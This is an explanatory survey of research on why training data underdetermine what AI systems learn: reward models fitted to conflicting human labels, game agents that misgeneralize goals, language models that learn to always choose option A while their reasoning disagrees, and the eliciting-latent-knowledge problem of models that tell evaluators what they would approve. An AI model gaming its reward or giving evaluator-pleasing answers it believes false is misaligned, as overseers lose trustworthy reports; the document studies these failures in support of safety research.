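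Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some labels judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two sets of labels cover different kinds of prompts, so an extended version adds artificial labels for the missing combinations of prompt and objective. When each kind of prompt came with only one objective in training, accuracy on the missing combinations was below 55 percent, even for reward models that received the objective as an input. Accuracy rose as they mixed prompts and objectives in the training data. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would provide such a mixture in real data.

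Intended factors also tend to occur together. In UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on versions of the dataset with different correlations, then tested them on answers where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5 percent after training with no correlation, 59.7 percent with a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8 percent with 0.9. These losses reflect a scarcity of examples that separate the two factors rather than underdetermination, because none of the correlations was perfect.

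### Pooled labels and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. When developers pool labels without recording who gave them, the annotator's identity becomes hidden context. Hidden context also includes the instructions an annotator followed and random lapses of judgment.

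A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each candidate's wins over every other candidate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO also follows the Borda count.

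Suppose three annotators rank three answers A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A. The table shows the votes each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, but B has the highest Borda score. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A. It therefore predicts that B beats A 58 percent of the time, although B won only 40 percent of the votes between them.

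This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with the most wins must have the highest score. B leads because every annotator preferred it to C. If the dataset compared only A and B, A would score higher, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers include.

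Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who favour A claimed to rank the answers A > C > B, the scores would become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A would win.

The Borda count can also give too little weight to a minority's strong preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, but the minority benefits greatly from the information. If 80 percent of users lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points, but the reward model still learns to score answers higher if they omit the grant.

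Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. But the learned ranking does match it if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. The harm therefore comes from systematic disagreement, such as when income determines who wants to hear about the grant.

They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, which has one part labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When the parts are combined, the labelling objective is hidden context because it affects the labels but isn't given to the model. On prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards, the model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1 percent for the one trained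 on both.

Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of this range penalises those that one objective favours and the other rejects. One version of the method reduced the rate to 13.4 percent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, against 68.2 percent for the ordinary model trained on the same data. The predicted range shows that labels conflict, but not whether the cause is lasting disagreement or noise, because the method treats both as hidden context.

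### What a 60–40 split can mean

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains that comparison data encode the probability that one answer beats another in a given context, whatever process produced the labels. Very different populations of annotators can produce the same probability. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly which populations could produce a given probability, and which further questions would distinguish them.

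Suppose 60 percent of labels favour answer A over answer B. Every annotator might lean slightly towards A and choose it 60 percent of the time. Alternatively, 60 percent of annotators might always choose A and the rest always choose B. Or 20 percent might always choose A while the rest have no preference and pick at random.

| Population | Labels for A | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives two different answers | "No preference", if allowed |
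|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two camps | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly indifferent | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

However many single anonymous labels developers collect, they can estimate only the first two columns of figures, which are the same for all three populations. Yet the populations call for different responses. Developers might average out the noise in the first, offer different answers to different users in the second, and treat either answer as acceptable in the third.

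Asking the same annotator twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be one annotator's two answers, with +1 for A and −1 for B, and let μ be the average over all annotators, here 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement by

τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ²,

which is the variance between the annotators' own average answers. They prove that τ is twice the gap between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator gives two different answers. It is 0 if everyone leans towards A, 0.96 for the two camps and 0.16 for the mostly indifferent population. Letting annotators state that they have no preference measures indifference directly. Only the two methods together determine both persistent disagreement and indifference.

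Developers could ask the repeated questions on a small part of the data and collect ordinary labels for the rest. The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are related only through that person's stable preferences. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, where this cannot happen.

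Repeated answers to one question also do not show how a person's preferences relate to each other. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise labels alone can fail to separate groups of annotators with systematically different preferences. They recommend richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons.

If half of the annotators rank three answers A > B > C and the other half rank them C > B > A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. The full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B never comes first, whereas random choice would put it first a third of the time. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four answers at a time, so their rankings could have revealed such patterns, but a reward model trained on the separate pairs cannot use them.

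## Game agents that learned the wrong goal

When annotators disagree, it is hard to say what a reward model should have learned from their labels. In a video game, the experimenters write the reward, so they know which goal they intended and can check whether an agent learned it. Several agents received the correct reward on every training level and still learned a different goal.

In goal misgeneralization, a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal, which led to the intended behaviour in training but no longer does. This differs from a loss of skill, in which the system gets stuck or acts at random. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained agents. They argue that it is potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill,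 because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while an agent with the wrong goal can do more harm the more capable it is.

A "goal" here is a description that helps predict what a system does, and the network need not represent it anywhere. To count a failure as goal misgeneralization, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would produce the intended behaviour.

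Koch and colleagues quantified the distinction in a 2022 revision of their paper by calculating the probability that a path across a grid came from an agent heading for some square, rather than from a simple device that reacts only to the square in front of it. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after its starting point moved.

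### Coins, cheese and keys

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

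"Get the coin" and "get to the end" fit every training level equally well, so the training data didn't determine which goal the agent would learn. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the second because it is simple in terms of actions, since the agent just has to move as far right as it can.

A score alone can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels with random coin positions. A script that only moved and jumped right got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent therefore collected most of its coins by running into them as it moved right, and its small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

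Even "the end of the level" is too simple a description of what the agent learned. Its network has two outputs, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The estimate was highest at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, even though the estimate was highest just before the wall. The reward estimate had generalised as if the goal were the wall, while the choice of actions had generalised as if the goal were to move right.

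Agents failed in similar ways in two more games. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

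The reward for a chest was correct throughout. But the agent encountered keys more often than rewards, and keys predicted rewards well, which may be why it appeared to treat keys as the goal rather than as a means to the reward.

### Colour, shape and chance

In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Koch and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 tests. Neither choice is an error, since the training levels don't establish whether colour or shape matters. The researchers concluded that inductive bias determines the choice in such cases.

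Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out what that bias was. They first noticed that shrinking the original game's picture for the agent made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The gem was therefore easier to see as well as the right colour. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference.

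When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how computers store colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and all of these work equally well in training. A pure green line contains no red, so an agent that relies on the red grid goes to the gem.

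A further test supports this account. On black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green. This preference explained 56 percent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Their apparent general preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which a new random seed could reverse.

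Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single model cannot tell whether it is typical.

In a different set of mazes, agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one object, or first one object and then another, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave every object a score and used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict choices. For 90 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' choices were largely consistent, although training had never required them to choose between two objects.

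Agents also continued to place some value on features of their first goal after training on a second goal without them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agent valued the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the goals could then significantly change the final preferences. The results therefore depend on the whole training history, but Brown and Young predicted many of these effects with a small model that tracks a few feature values through training.

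### How much variety corrects the goal

Koch and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin randomly placed 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. Agents ignored the coin less often as this percentage rose, and even 2 percent made a large difference. A commenter on the team's forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the chart as showing that 2 percent cut such failures to a third, but also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often. A small share of conflicting data can have a large effect on language models too.

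Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins placed randomly in only the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

The habit of going to the corner of the maze persisted under much more variation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a similar maze and varied how often the cheese was away from its usual corner during training. Ordinary training produced agents that ignored the cheese until it was away from the corner in about 10 percent of levels. The share of varied examples needed to prevent this therefore depends on the task.

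A developer can also ask a person to choose between possible goals. Armstrong and colleagues gave an algorithm unlabelled pictures from levels with random coin positions, and it constructed two reward functions that both fit the original training. One rewarded reaching the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand side. A person then compared two pictures, one scoring highly on each function, and chose the coin. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that pursued the average of the two functions. One human choice was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the candidates to two. The algorithm is proprietary, and the demonstration covers only this game.

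### Correct examples with an unintended reading

Goal misgeneralization can also occur outside games and reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues about sums such as j + o − 6. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the values of the two unknowns and then gives the answer. Gopher generated the right questions for sums with one or three unknowns. But for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

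The prompt told Gopher to give the value once it knew all the variables. Every example also fit a rule of asking at least one question first, and Gopher followed that rule. Like the Deep Value Benchmark, this tests a finished model's tendencies, not the effect of fine-tuning.

Shah and colleagues offer InstructGPT as a possible second case. The model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. If its training questions were mostly harmless, "give an informative answer" fitted them as well as "give an informative answer unless it would cause harm". But OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so the labellers might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the model learned what the labels rewarded, and the labels were at fault. More varied prompts would address the first problem, but faulty labels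 would call for better instructions to labellers.

In another example, the training data did contain evidence against the proxy goal. An agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but never earned points in training. Its training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present almost all of that time. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Overvaluing shields lost the agent very few points in a short game, so training did little to correct this. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have the problem.

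### Why training can tolerate the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They consider a true goal, a proxy goal and a large set of levels, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. A maze with the cheese in its usual corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, and they are the game's equivalent of distinguishing examples.

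Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Real training seldom finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels.
2. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.
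3. If α ≤ ε, this loss is within the tolerance, and training may stop there.

In deployment, such a policy can lose more than β · C on average. For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes and in all deployment mazes, the tolerance is 0.02, and C is 0.8. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.8 in deployment.

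With perfect training, ε would be zero, and any positive share of distinguishing levels would rule out a policy that fails on them. The data can therefore strictly determine the intended behaviour on those levels even though real training still accepts the wrong policy. The theorem shows that the wrong policy is acceptable, but it doesn't show that training will arrive at it.

### Training on the levels of greatest regret

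One remedy is to stop averaging over a fixed mixture of levels. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the return it misses there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected true return and π′ ranges over all policies. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose greatest regret on any level is smallest:

minimise over π: max_θ G(π; θ).

In practice, a second program, the adversary, repeatedly selects levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary selects mazes with the cheese outside the corner, so the agent trains on such mazes even though they were rare before.

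The guarantee holds because the policy can see which level it is on. Some policy is therefore best on every level, with zero regret on each. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, so its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of those levels, including the one in deployment. In the example, the corner-seeking policy has a regret above 0.8 on some mazes, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

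Choosing levels where the agent scores worst would not give the same protection, because an adversary could then pick mazes that no policy can solve, which teach the agent nothing about the goal. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so picking one does not help an adversary that maximizes regret.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that training can reach levels that distinguish the two goals, for example through a simulator. If every available level fits both goals, choosing among them cannot help, which researchers have also proved formally for ambiguous goals. The second is that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. For preference data, the second assumption would require labellers to judge the unusual cases correctly. If they did not, an adversary that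 searches for high regret would amplify their mistakes.

The experiments used three small grid worlds and tested agents only on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels in training at which ordinary training began to produce the intended goal.

| True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
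| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, every version produced the intended goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The best version, ACCEL, keeps a store of high-regret levels and makes small random edits to them. When the researchers gave it the exact regret, it did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

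Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on each level, which is seldom available outside such small worlds. A more realistic method estimates the best possible return as the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests world. High returns there are hard to achieve by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimated regret was well below the true regret, and the adversary selected the wrong levels.

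The adversaries also had to find distinguishing levels before they could repeat them, so most versions failed once such levels became rare enough. When its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if none of the original training levels were distinguishing.

### When the right answer is always option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (August 2026), Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar tested language models with a very simple proxy, the position of the correct answer. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A, then used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on them. The reward was correct on every example, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem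 or by choosing A. A control group trained on the same questions with the answers shuffled.

On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, many of the models chose A almost regardless of the problem. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the questions right, about what guessing would achieve. Its control got 67 percent right. A Llama model with 8 billion weights got 31 percent right, compared with 82 percent for its control.

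The larger Qwen models mostly continued to solve the problems. The training questions and reward were the same, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Size alone does not explain it, because the Llama model was larger than one of the Qwen models that continued to solve the problems.

The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and the reasoning was often right when the choice was wrong. In one case, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, but it chose option A, which was 3, instead of option D, which was 2. Mishra and colleagues measured such mismatches in two ways. A program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was the correct answer, and another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives mismatches as a share of all test questions.

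| Model | Program, shuffled training | Program, always A | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 0% | 29% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 0% | 19% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen, 14 billion weights | 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 0% | 16% | 2% | 29% |

The two measures differ considerably, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both rose sharply in the models that learned the shortcut. Only about three quarters of the shuffled questions have a correct answer other than A, so by the judge's count, the 3-billion-weight Qwen model reached the right answer in its reasoning on most of the questions it got wrong. It had kept its mathematical skill, but its final choice no longer depended on that skill.

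The order of training may have encouraged this separation. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, the letter and then the reasoning in the second, and the reasoning and then the letter in the third. The reward never depended on what the reasoning contained, so models lost no reward for contradicting it.

The habit also spread to questions unlike those in training. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, the smaller of these Qwen models chose A 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for its control. The experimenters also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when that was option A and never when it was option B, so what looked like a preference for murder was a preference for the option's position.

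Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. The 3-billion-weight Qwen model's reasoning and choices agreed again on almost every question in the mathematics test. The smaller model recovered less well. In two of its three training runs, it still chose A on about 84 percent of the general questions. It also still chose the killing option in 70 percent of samples when that option came first.

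## Honest answers versus answers an evaluator would approve

A program could check every answer from the models that learned to choose option A. Developers also want answers to questions that nobody can easily check, such as whether a long piece of software contains a hidden flaw. If they train a model only on questions that people can check, it may learn to say either what it believes or what an evaluator would accept, because both policies get a perfect score in training.

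*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by operating locks and sensors. Its predictor takes a proposed plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good, but some plans would keep a diamond on screen while a thief steals the real one. To predict the faked video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that the model uses but people cannot see.

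The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple break-ins that people fully understand. At least two kinds of reporter fit this training perfectly. One is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. Another is a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. Their answers differ only when the predictor foresees tampering that a person would miss.

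Christiano and colleagues see some reason to hope that training will produce the translator, because the predictor already represents what is happening and translating may be the most natural way to answer. But people supply the labels, and the simulator reproduces their mistakes as well as their correct answers. If the labels contain even one mistake, the simulator fits them better than the translator does.

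### A code checker with two possible goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. In one example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether pieces of code are correct. The training labels are all correct, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs that do not appear in the training data.

| Code | In training? | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
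|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug | No | Would be "correct" | Incorrect | Correct |

The evaluation simulator is a more general version of the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a program or another model.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

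P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ,

where P_A is probability according to the agent's model and o is what the agent observes. A football referee who relies on assistants with 99 percent accuracy will occasionally announce a wrong decision honestly. The definition covers only the agent's best guess. An agent that is 51 percent sure the code works and calls it correct, without mentioning the doubt, counts as honest.

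For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that, roughly, an agent that acts almost optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an almost accurate causal model of that environment. If its observations also determine the answer, its best guess will be right. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honesty, at least in training.

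Friedl and colleagues call the remaining difficulty goal-environment ambiguity. Training is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under all the training conditions. When the coin was always at the far right of the CoinRun levels, training was ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the end.

### Mistakes the agent can predict

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes in training learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely label differs from the most likely truth. They prove that when the mistakes are learnable, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

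For example, suppose the agent can always recognise a particular timing bug, but the engineer labels code with that bug "correct" 80 percent of the time. The agent earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the engineer's label and 0 otherwise, so answering "correct" earns 0.8 on average and answering "incorrect" earns 0.2. A fully capable agent always takes the option with the highest expected reward, so it answers "correct". The theorem of Richens and Everitt implies that this agent also has an accurate model of the world, which includes the bug, so its answer contradicts its own belief.

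Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer missed the timing bug only 20 percent of the time, and the agent could not tell when, the honest answer would earn 0.8 on average and remain the best choice. But even if the engineer mislabels only 1 percent of all snippets, the agent can learn those mistakes if it can tell which snippets are affected.

The detailed proof covers the conditions in which the mistakes occur. An agent that copied the engineer's mistakes about timing bugs but answered everything else honestly would also count as dishonest, because the definition requires every answer to be honest. The practical harm would depend on how far the copying spread beyond timing bugs.

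### Perfect labels do not guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who is never wrong in training but would be wrong in at least one case outside it. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator.

1. In training the evaluator's label is always the most probable true answer, so the same policies are best for both goals. The training is ambiguous between them.
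2. Outside training there are cases, such as the subtle bugs, where the evaluator is wrong. The best answers for the two goals differ there.
3. Some agent pursues the goal of matching the evaluator everywhere, with full competence. It is also optimal for the honest goal throughout training.
4. A training method that might produce any agent that is fully capable in training might therefore produce this one.

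Only the first two steps concern honesty. The last two are a general lemma about goal misgeneralization, which applies to any two goals that the training data doesn't distinguish but that lead to very different results elsewhere.

More labelled snippets of the same kind cannot help. Labelling harder code would not help either, because the two policies differ only where the engineer's label would be wrong, and training on those labels would reward the simulator.

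### How much depends on indifference

The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible but does not give its probability. Its conclusion would hold even for a training method that produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000.

The theorem depends on the assumption that training is indifferent between fully capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as ruling out any guarantee from feedback on behaviour alone. But the theorem doesn't cover a method that developers know to favour honest agents, even if it uses only behavioural feedback.

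Real training is rarely indifferent in the ordinary sense. Inductive bias and pretraining affected what reward models learned from identical labels, and which game agents or arithmetic models adopted a proxy goal. These influences could favour the simulator as easily as the honest policy. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, developers would need to know that the bias favours honesty, and they cannot learn this from the theorem.

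Access to a model's internals might also avoid the theorem's result. The theorem covers feedback that depends on the agent's answers, so it does not apply if developers can read the agent's beliefs directly and reward answers that match them. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this approach.

They also make the problem easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question has a clear meaning. If an advanced system used very different concepts, even defining an honest answer to a question about diamonds would be hard.

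### Better data and better simulators

Developers could look for examples that the evaluator would get wrong but someone else knows the answer to. Christiano and colleagues consider several such strategies and, for each, look for a dishonest reporter that would still fit the data.

One strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose there are 100 software flaws that a person could exploit. The operator uses flaw number 9, and an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized. But a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough person, who checks all 100, answers correctly, even though it still fails when the AI exploits a physical effect that no person knows about.

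AI assistants could help people learn about such effects and label more difficult cases. A dishonest reporter that still fit the labels would simulate the best-informed person that the available computing power could produce. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than teaching it to people, so the vault's AI could still contain knowledge that this simulated person lacks.

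A more speculative method would search for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions, then have people adopt it. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could not use it to label anything about diamonds.

Each improvement in the data excludes the previous simulator and leaves a better-informed one. Christiano and colleagues conclude that developers also need some influence on training that favours the translator when both fit the data. They found counterexamples to several proposals for this too. However, they wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy that fails in a plausible scenario. A better-informed simulator would also give fewer wrong answers, so these strategies may be useful even without a guarantee.

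### What models learn from easy questions

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and found that they could usefully score solutions to the harder levels, which shows that a skill learned on easy questions can carry over to hard ones. The result is weaker evidence about honesty, because the experiment did not separate correct solutions from incorrect ones that people would accept.

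In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests and studied pretrained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, using prompts and probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, so these experiments also test whether access to that activity solves the problem.

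One probe was trained on labelled comparisons of numbers and then tested on solutions to school mathematics problems. Another, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It adds "yes" and "no" to each claim and looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. Truth should produce this pattern, but other features can too.

In one test, each problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the experimenters added a conspicuous feature to one of them at random, such as extra punctuation or a character in the prompt who agreed with it. Accuracy fell most for the features that were most salient to the model.

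In another test, the prompt was about either the factual correctness or the political leaning of public statements. Most methods did well on political leaning and poorly on correctness, because they found the more salient feature regardless of which one the prompt was about.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets that contained almost only correct or safe examples, and others that mixed mathematics with political claims that have no objective answer. Every existing method they evaluated did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones. Combining several predictors, or combining easy labels with unlabelled hard examples, helped only sometimes. The failure rates may not carry over to the best current models, because the models tested were much weaker and answered without written reasoning. But the results show that probes are also underdetermined, since a direction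 inside a network that fits the available examples may represent something other than truth.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, ran a test closer to the code checker. They gave language models examples of obviously true claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and obviously false ones. They then asked about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and about common misconceptions. "True" and "sounds true" fit all the examples equally well, so only the new claims distinguish them.

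Wen and colleagues tested copies of the open Olmo 3 models saved at different points in pretraining and found that the preferred reading switched repeatedly from copy to copy. The same thing happened in a simpler test, where the answers to the example sums were 1, 2 and 3, so a model could either solve the next sum or continue the sequence with 4. The 32-billion-weight model was 81 percent accurate after reading 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0 percent accurate after 2.19 trillion, and 82 percent accurate after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

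A single further training step barely changed the models' answers, so the switches are not momentary noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow solutions compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data affect which one the model uses. Larger models used the general solution more often but behaved just as erratically on harder tasks.

These tests used examples in a prompt, but the choice of saved copy also affected the results of later fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues picked one copy that had done consistently well on their tests and one that had done badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3 percent on difficult science questions and the second 29.8 percent. After general training with some safety examples, the first scored 53 percent and the second 21 percent on resisting attacks that supply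 the opening words of a harmful answer. Wen and colleagues chose these two copies for their contrast, so the usual difference is probably smaller. Still, inductive bias towards the intended reading seems to be a variable property of language models that developers can measure and select for.

### How far known behaviour limits new behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well developers can predict an agent's answers to unfamiliar questions by watching it closely on familiar ones. They generously assume that observers know the agent's goal, that the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, and that it has correctly learned the effects of its actions in the training environment. Observers still don't know what the agent believes about other conditions.

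In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. The table gives the shares of all patients in the training conditions.

| Patients | Share | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Poor blood pressure | 60% | 20% | 20% |

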